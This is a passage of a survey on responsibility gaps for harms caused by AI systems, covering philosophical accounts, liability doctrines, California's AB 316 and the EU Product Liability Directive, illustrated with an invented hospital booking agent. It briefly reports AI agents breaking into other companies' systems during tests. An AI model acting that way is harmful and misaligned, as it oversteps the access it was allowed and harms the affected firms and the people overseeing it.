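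The last step does not quite follow. If a company could deserve blame when none of its employees did, blame would be fitting and possible, although no human being would be its target. The argument therefore needs the premise that the artificial agent itself cannot be blamed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this premise for machines, at least as a working assumption, but not for companies. Even with this premise added, they refute only definitions of a gap that require blame to actually be fitting. Da Silva's definition requires only a clash between intuitions and theories, which can occur without contradiction because the intuitions may be wrong.

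Their explanation of why people believe in gaps is more persuasive. People often conclude too quickly from a bad outcome that someone deserves blame, and they overlook those who are indirectly responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish "operators", who contribute directly to what an organisation or machine does, from "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers, safety officers and regulators. An operator's excuse can often be traced to an enabler's failure, as when workers run a machine that the safety officers neglected to make safe. For the same reason, a firm that sets up an AI agent to do its wrongdoing is still to blame for setting it up.

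Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose looking for control gaps instead. A control gap generally exists when someone has less control over a system than they should. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply the idea to the agent itself, which has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it cannot respond to moral reasons. They hold that this happens exactly when the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. The enablers of an artificial agent have a "duty of moral control", which requires them to prevent or close such gaps.

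A control gap can exist before anyone comes to harm. The booking agent had one on the day the hospital installed it, because it was likely to overlook the word "urgent". Its enablers could have improved its abilities or given staff more effective control over it. They could also have reduced the need for control by adding technical safeguards or restricting the agent to letters with a completed priority box. A responsibility gap, by contrast, is noticed only after a harm, when people ask whom to blame.

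Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that on this account a machine becomes acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that they are not committed to this, since the standard for machines may be higher. We might forgive a tired clerk's mistake but expect a firm to fix software that makes the same one. This answers the objection but leaves open how much risk is acceptable, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about where the control gaps are.

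Hidden dangers are a harder problem for the account. Suppose the garden robot was very likely to injure the neighbour within a month, and no careful engineer could have discovered this. If the robot had a control gap, nobody was to blame for the gap, yet Veluwenkamp and Hindriks attribute such gaps in artificial agents to a failure by the enablers. They also hold that any blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk, which would mean that the robot had no control gap. But it would be odd to call such a dangerous robot acceptable just because nobody could have known about the danger. It seems better to say that the robot had a control gap and that its maker was blameless until she learned of the danger. She would then have a duty to stop or repair the robot.

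In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp proposes separating problems of knowledge from problems of control. Using a single term for both could lead a hospital to buy better logs when its clerk needed an override button.

### What would settle the disagreements

Some of these disputes are about the meaning of "responsibility" or "gap". Champagne and Königs could agree about every harm that AI has caused and still disagree about whether a harmless gap should be called a gap. The incoherence argument and Tigard's argument also depend heavily on how we define a gap. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that writers in this debate use "responsibility" differently. For example, Sparrow is mainly concerned with whether an AI system can deserve punishment, while others use the word to mean an obligation to explain and justify conduct. Learning more about an AI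 system would not settle which sense is correct.

Other disagreements depend on facts about control and knowledge. Himmelreich, Nyholm and Köhler are right about a particular system only if somebody had reason to expect that kind of harm and could have tested, updated, stopped or chosen not to use the system. Investigators can often establish this from test reports, contracts and logs. For the invented booking agent, the evidence would probably favour them, since the firm could have tested letters with an empty priority box. The evidence would favour Matthias if no reasonable test could have revealed a machine's dangers.

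The remaining disputes are about what blame is for. Königs's argument about incentives treats blame as a way to make people careful, so he can accept a harm without a culprit if everyone was already careful. Sparrow thinks having someone responsible for a death shows respect for the person who died. People who want retribution think a wrongdoer should suffer even if this makes nobody safer. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, questions whether the practice of blaming people is worth preserving. Two people could read the same complete log of the patient's booking, agree that nobody was careless, and still disagree about whether the lack of a culprit is a further loss to her.

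## Proposals for closing the gap

Most proposals for closing a responsibility gap make someone accountable, liable or actively responsible, rather than trying to find someone to blame. They disagree about who that should be and why.

### Designing for control

One approach is to build systems that leave no gap in the first place. In the debate about autonomous weapons, campaigners and several governments called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define it by two conditions, which they adapt from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control:

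- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, as the people who design and use it would see them, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

Having a person approve every action satisfies neither condition if she only presses a button by reflex when a light comes on.

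The tracking condition draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what a system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. It classified its photographs well, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The hospital's booking agent has a similar fault if it uses only the priority box. If doctors tick the box on 98% of urgent letters, the agent will handle 98% of those letters correctly, and its score on an ordinary accuracy test may look reassuring. The application firm could find the fault by adding the word "urgent" to the text of old letters, changing nothing else, and checking whether the bookings change.

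Tracing starts from cases like the drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash goes back to her decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people. A pilot should check before a flight whether the collision-avoidance system will let him act as he should in an emergency. He has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this check. If he checked properly and the system still locked him into a collision, responsibility may trace back to the engineers and inspectors. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

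Users and designers therefore become responsible, mainly in the active sense, and may be culpable if they neglect these duties. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that a company cannot meet the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming someone as responsible. That person needs suitable training and a practical way to act, both of which the booking clerk with nine hundred bookings a day lacks.

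Kozlovski's main objection concerns tracking. Sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, yet the options are not equally good, as when someone chooses between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. The booking agent might face such a choice if two patients wanted the last early slot, one in severe pain and the other with a small risk of paralysis. If the doctors' reasons favour neither patient, the agent has no verdict to track, and its choice will depend on how it happened to be designed or trained. Kozlovski examines three methods for deciding which reasons a system should follow, finds that none deals adequately with this problem, and leaves the solution to later research. The hospital could have the agent pass such cases to a doctor, but the agent would first have to recognise them.

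The two conditions for meaningful human control also do not require the reasons a system responds to to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad goals. In a multi-agent system with a thousand possible chains, perhaps nobody understands enough for tracing to succeed. That is a good reason not to install the system, but it does not help a patient the system has already harmed.

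### Taking responsibility by choice

One way to close a responsibility gap may be for someone to take responsibility voluntarily after a harm. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI creates such gaps and argues that a person can make herself responsible by declaring that she is, much as she can create an obligation by making a promise.

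Kiener calls the responsibility she takes on "answerability". It is roughly accountability, though it may bring further duties, such as apologising, following up on the victim's recovery and taking precautions against a repeat.

Kiener builds on David Owens's view that promises exist because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. On Kiener's account, victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, and in being able to release the other person from that duty. An explanation given as a favour does not satisfy this interest, because the victim has no right to insist on it.

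Only people involved in developing or using the system can take on this responsibility. A stranger who claimed it might insult the victim or distract attention from those who ought to come forward. Kiener thinks the offer is worth more from someone whose contribution was important and close to the harm. The offer may also help when many people each bear a little responsibility, since one of them could become the person the patient questions.

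Kiener rejects a stronger proposal that Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made in 2015. It would require military commanders, as a condition of their post, to agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener argues that agreeing to be blamed does not make blame fitting for a commander who is not at fault, and that a commander who is at fault deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it.

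The weakness of Kiener's own proposal is that people can decline to take responsibility, and those with the most embarrassing answers have the most reason to do so. Kiener says that taking responsibility can be generous, and even a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do it. But he admits that nothing guarantees anyone will come forward. He therefore suggests "strict answerability", under which people must agree, before taking certain posts, to answer for a system's harms. This is easier to justify than Champagne and Tonkens's condition, because having to explain a harm is a much lighter burden than punishment.

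The hospital could write such a duty into the contract of its head of bookings. She could explain why the hospital bought the agent and how the hospital tested it, but the patient wants to know why the model ignored the word "urgent", and she might not be able to say if the developer alone knows. For that explanation, the hospital would need the same commitment from its suppliers.

### Makers and parents

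Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, thinks that the makers of a system owe its victims something even if they never volunteer to take responsibility. In the same way, if a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would seem to misunderstand something about being parents.

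Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement". The parents did not pour the gravy, but they shaped the child who did, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. Dog owners have a similar relation to their dogs. Computing professionals also have this relation to their systems, because they choose the training data, decide what the system is rewarded for, and judge when training is complete. They are also usually in the best position to anticipate harm and correct it.

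Goetze argues that when a system harms someone, its makers should do much of what a culpable person would have to do, even though they do not deserve blame. They should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation if they can, and change the system.

The comparison with parents makes it plausible that someone can owe an apology without being at fault, but it is less helpful for deciding who owes it. A child usually has one or two parents, but a language model may have hundreds of makers, and Goetze also counts those who authorise and use a system as entangled with it. The patient hardly wants an apology from each of them. Many of the engineers will also lack the authority to speak for their company or change the model.

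Goetze holds that the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. This seems wrong for engineers. If two of them did the same work on the booking agent, on his view the one who cares only about her salary would owe the patient less than her devoted colleague. Their knowledge of the system and their power to repair it would be a better measure of the duty.

Someone who ignores a duty of this kind may also suffer no consequences. Goetze points out that computing associations can expel members who break their codes of ethics but, unlike medical and legal bodies, cannot stop them from practising.

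### Responsibility at every node

In 2016 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a scheme he called "faultless responsibility" for harms that arise from many acts, none of them wrong in itself. It would make every party that was causally relevant to the harm fully responsible for it by default, whatever that party intended. The scheme borrows from strict liability in law and from backpropagation, a method of training neural networks that works backwards from an error in the output to adjust the connections that contributed to it.

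Applied to five of the parties behind the booking agent, the scheme would run roughly as follows:

1. Identify the harm, which is that urgent letters end up in the routine queue.
2. Identify the parties that contributed: the data supplier, the developer, the application firm, the hospital and the family doctor.
3. Hold each of them fully responsible. Each bears the whole responsibility and not a fifth of it.
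4. Let each party rebut this. The data supplier drops out if it can show that nobody used its letters to train the model.
5. Work back from the harm through the remaining parties and change what they do. The hospital might make the priority box compulsory, for instance, and the application firm might send every letter containing "urgent" to a clerk.
6. See whether urgent letters still go astray, and repeat the process if they do.

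Floridi wanted every party to know about the scheme in advance, and to know that the others know about it too. Each party then has a reason to take care before anything goes wrong.

Holding every contributor fully responsible avoids Coeckelbergh's question of how much responsibility each one bears, but it treats minor and major contributors alike. The family doctor, who left one box empty on one letter, would be as responsible as the application firm, whose priority rules affected every letter.

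Whether this is fair to the doctor depends on what he is responsible for doing. It would be unfair to blame him or make him pay for all of the patient's disability. Asking him to examine his own part and fill in the box next time is fair, because it takes almost no effort.

The fifth step can also account for the size of each contribution. Suppose 100 urgent letters go astray in sixteen weeks. The firm's new rule would have caught 95 of them and a compulsory box would have prevented 90, but more care by this doctor would have prevented only one. Anyone working back from the harm would start with the firm and the hospital, though the third step treats all five parties alike. The scheme therefore seems better suited to repair than to assigning blame. It still needs someone with the authority to carry out the repairs, since five fully responsible parties may each leave the work to the others.

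*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) proposes treating minor contributors more fairly by holding different parties accountable in different ways. For example, the company that designed a weapon might have to compensate the victims, while the commander who deployed it loses the chance of promotion. In the hospital case, the application firm could pay compensation, the hospital could explain what happened, and the doctor could receive a reminder.

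### Companies as responsible agents

An organisation might also be responsible in its own right. Philip Pettit defended this view in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), and again with Christian List in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, the group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to form judgements about the options from the evidence, and have enough control to act on those judgements. A group can form such judgements only if it has a procedure for turning its members' views into a view of its own.

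Pettit uses the example of a tenure committee to show that a group's view can differ from its members' views. Da Silva (2024) discusses it in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*. An applicant needs a rating of "excellent" on every criterion. With three members and three criteria, the committee might vote like this:

| | Research | Teaching | Service | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | Excellent | Excellent | Not excellent | No |
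| **Member 2** | Excellent | Not excellent | Excellent | No |
| **Member 3** | Not excellent | Excellent | Excellent | No |
| **Majority** | Excellent | Excellent | Excellent | No |

Each member votes consistently, so the applicant cannot fault any of them. Yet on each criterion, most of the committee thinks she is excellent, and every member votes against her. If the committee had voted on each criterion separately, she would have received tenure. Pettit thinks somebody should be accountable for this result, and the committee is the natural candidate because its way of deciding produced the result.

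A hospital with a board, a budget and a complaints process can plausibly meet the three conditions, and so can each of its suppliers. As a group they probably can't, because they have no common procedure for judging whether the agent misreads letters and no body that can make them all act on the result. Da Silva imagines independent developers who each build part of a diagnostic tool in a shared garage. Their separate failings might together account for the harm the tool does, yet the developers may lack the structure of a group agent. Such cases may be common. De Jong notes that automated cars often come from networks of developers with no clear hierarchy.

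Group responsibility can therefore close a gap inside a company more easily than one between companies. The hospital and its suppliers could come closer to meeting the conditions for group responsibility by setting up a joint safety board with the power to suspend the agent. They may not want to do this if the board would make them responsible for more.

A company cannot do everything that people expect of someone responsible. It can pay damages, but it cannot suffer punishment as a person does. Its chief executive can apologise on its behalf, although a new one may not know why her predecessor made the decision.

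### Holding the machine responsible

In 2021 List extended his work on group agents to machines. According to Danaher, List argued that some AI systems may be enough like group agents to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, in which case the system itself would fill the responsibility gap. The reasoning is that if a company can be responsible without having a human mind, perhaps a program with goals, judgements and control over its actions can be too.

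Floridi and Jeff Sanders had earlier proposed a lower standard for moral agency. According to *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, they count software as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings and can change both its own state and the rules by which that state changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause good or evil. The booking agent might qualify once it had a memory that altered its behaviour. But something that causes harm cannot necessarily answer for it. *Moral zombies* connects moral agency with governing oneself, responding to reasons and being answerable to others, and denies that algorithms are moral agents.

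Even if a machine could be responsible in theory, Sparrow's doubts about punishing it would remain. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports a similar objection, that praise and blame would mean nothing to a machine. Thomas Hellström has suggested that systems trained by reinforcement learning may respond to something like praise and blame, since rewards and penalties change what they do. Goetze answers that rewarding and penalizing a system is more like retraining a dangerous dog than holding someone responsible.

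That difference may not matter much to people who care only about preventing the next harm. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) suggests that, on a purely forward-looking view, institutions may find it easier to assign responsibility to machines than to people, because engineers can test a machine's risks and reduce them step by step. It also warns that we might then treat machines more leniently than people after a harm. Engineers still have to do the retraining, so the active responsibility remains with them.

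Making the machine pay has a similar problem. A law could require each agent to have its own compensation fund, but its owner would have to supply the money and might provide too little. When a court fines a company, its managers and shareholders feel the loss and have a reason to change how it operates. A fine on the booking agent would affect only the people who own or fund it, so it would be simpler to hold them responsible directly. List himself treats this as the second-best solution. If AI systems cannot be responsible, he would require that, before they go on the market, someone accept strict liability for the harm they do.

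### Control given up for gain

In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) proposes giving the main responsibility to people who intentionally and voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that caused the later loss of control, and who expected to benefit personally. A hospital director who replaced the clerks with the agent to earn a bonus for cutting costs would meet both conditions.

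Basing liability on benefit is appealing because people who expect to gain from a risk should not leave others to bear the losses. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) notes that the law often does not make benefit an explicit ground of liability, although strict liability and product liability arguably rest partly on it.

Gong claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one person who meets both conditions. This seems too strong. A manager on a fixed salary may install the agent only because she expects it to help patients. If her satisfaction at helping them counts as a personal benefit, the second condition excludes almost nobody. People can also lose control gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up. The clerks might check every booking in the first year, one in ten in the second and none in the third.

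In other cases, too many parties meet both conditions. The developer, the application firm and the hospital may all have expected to profit from letting the agent work unsupervised, and the conditions provide no way to rank them.

Gong's conditions work better for deciding who should pay than for deciding who deserves blame. The retired engineer chose to let her garden robot learn by itself, and she wanted the tidy lawn. Even if she could not have foreseen how it would injure her neighbour, it seems fairer for her to bear the cost than for him to bear it.

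### When to fill a gap

Da Silva doubts that we should fill every gap. He understands filling a gap as having someone who is not fully responsible for a harm do some of what a responsible person would do, such as apologising or paying compensation. This has costs, since it asks something of a person that the best theories of responsibility do not. He would therefore ask someone to fill a gap only under six conditions:

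1. The harm is more than trivial. Nobody need answer for a pricing tool that occasionally adds a dollar to a film rental.
2. The gap is unavoidable, or there is good reason to let it arise. Banning a very effective cancer test to avoid a few blameless errors would leave far more people ill.
3. Someone is able to address the harm.
4. Doing so serves a purpose of holding people responsible, such as compensation or an explanation. A bare desire to see someone suffer does not count.
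5. There is a particular person or body that we can fairly ask.
6. No acceptable alternative would achieve the same purpose.

The fifth condition rules out scapegoats. In one of Da Silva's cases, several teams build parts of a diagnostic tool, and the licence requires them to name a person who will be responsible for its errors. A lottery picks one team, which votes for its least popular member, an assistant who had little to do with the design. In another, a government allows a valuable tool on the market only if one of its developers accepts responsibility for all the harm it does. This developer helped make the tool, but it is still unfair for one person to bear the burden when so many others benefit.

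Himmelreich and Holly Lawford-Smith are more permissive. They imagine a company that contaminates a water supply and asks its night cleaner, who had nothing to do with the contamination, to resign and make a large donation on its behalf. They accept this if the cleaner freely agrees in return for generous compensation. Da Silva disagrees and adds that the cleaner could not properly apologize.

A drawback of the six conditions is that Da Silva does not settle which purposes of responsibility matter most. He also concedes that the second condition gives less guidance once a gap that should never have arisen exists, although the other five still apply.

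These conditions give a fairly clear answer for a patient whose scan the agent delayed even though everyone had tested it carefully. Her injury is serious, and the hospital had good reason to use an agent that misfiled fewer letters than its clerks. If the country has a no-fault compensation fund, she can receive money without anyone at the hospital taking responsibility for her injury, so the sixth condition rules out asking a member of staff to pay. But she can't learn from the fund what happened to her letter. The manager who chose the agent is a suitable person to ask for an explanation, because the manager can obtain the hospital's records and has the authority to change the referral form.

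## How liability law divides the cost of a harm

Courts often order people and companies to pay for a harm without deciding whether anyone is morally to blame. They can do this because the main liability doctrines set conditions that are easier to meet than those for moral blame, or simply different.

### Four doctrines

Negligence is the closest of these doctrines to ordinary blame. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that under the state's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. The firm that never tested the hospital's booking agent on letters with an empty priority box can therefore be liable for the late scan, even if, on Zimmerman's view, none of its engineers is to blame.

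Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The patient has to prove that the agent was defective, but she doesn't have to show which engineer should have done what.

An employer must also pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the employer remains liable if an employee makes a minor "detour" from his duties, but not if he goes on a "frolic", a substantial departure for his own purposes. Someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Software is not an employee and cannot itself commit a legal wrong, so lawyers can apply these rules to the booking agent only by analogy.

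When several parties are liable for the same harm, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of them. Whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the others. If one of the hospital's suppliers is bankrupt, the other suppliers bear its share and the patient still receives full compensation.

### Three firms and one precaution

These doctrines also affect how much care firms take. Suppose a fault in the booking agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, so the expected loss is $100,000. Any one of the developer, the fine-tuning firm and the application firm could remove the fault for $40,000. Each firm considers only its own expected costs.

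If each firm must bear a third of any loss, its expected cost is 1% of $3.33 million, or about $33,000. No firm will spend $40,000 to save $33,000, so nobody removes the fault. If the application firm must bear the whole loss, it will spend $40,000 to remove the fault because doing so saves it $100,000.

That changes if the application firm has only $3 million. It cannot lose more than it has, so its expected cost is 1% of $3 million, or $30,000, and it does nothing. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed this effect, in which a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to them.

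| Who bears the loss | Expected cost to each | Does anyone spend $40,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvent firms, a third each | $33,000 | No |
| Two solvent firms, half each | $50,000 | Yes, unless each waits for the other |
| One solvent firm | $100,000 | Yes |
| One firm with $3 million | $30,000 | No |

The three firms could solve the problem themselves by splitting the $40,000, at about $13,000 each. But they would have to know about the fault and about one another, and Cobbe and colleagues found that companies in an AI supply chain often lack that knowledge.

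Joint and several liability does not solve this problem either. A patient could collect the full $10 million from the developer, but if the developer then recovered two-thirds of that from the other firms, each firm would still expect to pay $33,000. The developer has a stronger reason to act under this rule only if it expects the others to be unable to pay.

A negligence rule can change the first result, because a court does not have to hold all three firms liable. It might find that only the application firm breached its duty, since that firm configured the agent and could most easily have tested it. If the application firm expected this, it would remove the fault. But if the firms expected the court to find all three negligent and divide the loss equally, each would again face a payment of $33,000, and none would remove the fault. A negligence rule therefore helps here only if the firms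 can tell in advance that the duty falls on one or two of them. Shavell's model has a single injurer, so it does not show how a court should choose which firms owe the duty.

Negligence does have another advantage in his model when a precaution reduces a risk without removing it. Suppose the $40,000 precaution would cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.4%, and the only liable firm has $6 million. Under strict liability, the precaution would lower the firm's expected payment from $60,000 to $24,000, saving only $36,000, so the firm does nothing. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing even if the harm occurs, so the precaution saves the full $60,000 and the firm takes it.

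*On the Judgment Proof Problem* replies that this result depends on treating care as effort. If care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence does, partly because a victim can't collect money the firm has already spent on precautions. This makes almost no difference in the example. Spending $40,000 on precautions leaves the firm with $40,000 less to lose, which lowers its expected liability by $160 at a 0.4% chance of harm.

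One remedy for the firm with $3 million is compulsory insurance. If an insurer charges $100,000 for full cover but nothing once the firm has removed the fault, the firm will remove it. The firm is unlikely to buy such a policy voluntarily, because 70% of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the patients. The insurer must also be able to check what the firm did. If it can't, the premium is the same whether or not the firm removes the fault, and an insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. For the booking agent, the insurer could ask for the results of a test on several thousand old letters. It may be much harder to check how well a developer supervises an agent that works for days at a time.

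Lawmakers could also require firms to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this may keep some firms out of an activity they ought to be free to pursue. A small company might easily afford the expected loss of $100,000 but not have $10 million in the bank. Another option is to extend liability to a richer party that controls the firm, such as its parent company.

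### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) is an archive copy of the full text.

The law is narrow because it bars only this defense. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully, though an airline had tried something similar before a Canadian tribunal and lost. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might also exclude useful evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified this point, according to an analysis for the California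 Legislature (2025). The final text lets defendants present any other defense, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

A developer can therefore still use much of Matthias's argument. Although it may not argue that the agent caused the harm by itself, it may argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen that an agent would do this. AB 316 also does not divide the loss among the three firms in the example, since each may still present evidence that the other two were at fault.

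### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, goes further by treating software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for defective software even if it was not careless. The directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

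The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products released on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so a patient harmed in 2027 by a booking agent that went on sale in 2025 would probably have to rely on the old rules.

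A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. They may also consider the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, including through its power to issue updates. The maker of Matthias's lift could not avoid liability just by showing that its software was safe on the day of installation.

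Under the directive, the patient could sue the application firm as the agent's manufacturer. She could also sue the model's developer if the model was a defective component that made the agent defective. If both are liable, she can collect full compensation from either, and neither can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her. This removes part of the barrier that Nissenbaum calls "ownership without liability".

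The firms can still divide the cost among themselves by contract, however. A large developer might require a small application firm to cover all claims, which would leave the loss with the company least able to pay. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover anything from a very small company that supplied a software component. Such an agreement could improve safety in the three-firm example. If the fine-tuning firm and the developer were both small, and the application firm had waived its claims against them, the application firm would expect to bear the whole loss and would remove the fault.

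Several rules make it easier for injured people to prove their case:

- If the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the firm fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
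- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The firm can rebut all these presumptions. A firm that never kept a log may also have nothing to disclose, since its duty covers only evidence at its disposal. The patient would then have to rely on another presumption. For example, she could argue that filing a letter marked "urgent" in the routine queue is an obvious malfunction.

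One of the defenses keeps the knowledge condition. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Its own failure to discover the defect is not enough. The defense would fail for the application firm, because it could have found the fault by testing old letters. It might succeed for a company selling a robot like the retired engineer's if no known test could have revealed the dangerous movement, and the injured neighbour would then bear the cost. Member states may keep existing laws that deny this defense and introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

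The directive also leaves out many losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. The executive in Matthias's lift could not recover the money he lost by missing his meeting. The company whose systems Hilbert's cybersecurity agent broke into could not claim either, though other laws might help it. A developer could also defend itself by arguing that a model it was still testing had not yet reached the market or entered service.

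### The directive that the EU withdrew

The hospital did not make the agent, and the law does not treat it as the manufacturer unless it substantially modified the agent. If the hospital was careless in choosing or monitoring the agent, the patient has to sue under national law. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with such claims. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

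The proposal never became law. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025, lists it as withdrawn. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A parliamentary committee had already called the directive premature and unnecessary.

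The argument resumed in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, and that one of them wants the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replies that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the Act deals adequately with the risks of autonomous agents.

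Kokalari and Virkkunen may be right about preventing harm, but the AI Act does little for people after they have been harmed. Regulators can use it to demand information and fine companies, but the fines do not compensate victims. Some victims can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, but businesses cannot, and neither can patients whose only complaint is that a hospital carelessly used a product that wasn't defective.

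### When agents from several firms combine

AB 316 and the EU directive work best when the victim can identify the system that harmed her and the company that made it. In a 2026 blog post, Srinivasan argues that multi-agent systems make both hard to identify. A coordinating agent may pass a task to another company's agent, which calls a third company's agent, and nobody chose that combination. She describes three problems for the courts.

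Product liability law distinguishes the company that assembles a product from those that supply its component parts, and usually assumes that the assembler chose the parts. A coordinating agent may recruit other agents that its developer has never heard of, so a court would have to decide whether that developer counts as an assembler.

The EU directive may already make a firm liable for defective agents that its own agent recruits. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for defective components within its control, which includes authorising or consenting to someone else connecting a component. A firm that sells an agent designed to recruit other agents has arguably consented to the connections that agent makes. Courts have not yet tested this reading, and they might hesitate to apply it if the recruited agent then recruited others on its own.

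Srinivasan's second problem is with employers' liability, which she argues requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. She argues that this chain of authority breaks when software delegates across companies. This overstates the requirement, since an employer is liable for many acts it never specifically authorised, such as a driver's crash on a delivery round. The difficulty is that none of the three companies is clearly in the employer's position. Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 does not specify which of several companies is barred from using the autonomy defense. But its wording covers every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so presumably all of them are barred. The statute does lack a rule for dividing the loss among them.

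The third problem is proof. Courts have long dealt with harms caused by several wrongdoers, but a plaintiff generally has to show that each defendant contributed. If nobody recorded what the agents told one another, she may be unable to tell which one put her at the back of the queue. Joint and several liability does not help her until she has established who is liable. This seems the hardest of the three problems for a court to solve by itself, because a judge cannot recreate a missing record by stretching an old doctrine.

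Srinivasan proposes three remedies:

1. **Records at each handoff.** Every time one agent passes work to another, the system would keep a record much like the one Solozobov proposes, and would add who built the agent.
2. **Agent identity.** A common standard would let anyone verify which developer is behind an agent, since a perfect log of what "agent 4471" did is of little use if nobody knows whose agent it was.
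3. **Rules for dividing the loss.** Lawmakers could choose joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility.

Engineers are already building some of what the first two remedies need. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, with identity as a priority. OpenTelemetry, a software project, has published common formats for recording what agents do, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents from different companies communicate. Srinivasan complains that no law requires companies to use such tools for this purpose.

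Good records still need interpretation. Du and Chen cite a benchmark in which the best methods of their type identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Their own system replays the events without a suspect command to see whether the harm would still have occurred. In a test on agents solving mathematics problems, it cut errors to about a third of the standard method's. The replay is exact only if investigators can run the same models again under the same conditions. They get only a statistical estimate if a company hosts the model on its own servers. They also miss any influence that did not pass through the recorded messages.

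A default defendant would help even where records are poor. In the three-firm example, presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is liable would raise that firm's expected cost from $33,000 to $100,000, and the firm would then fix the fault. It would also have a reason to keep good records and avoid agents that keep none, because it could rebut the presumption by showing that another firm was responsible. Choosing this developer as the default seems fair because it can restrict which agents its product may recruit.

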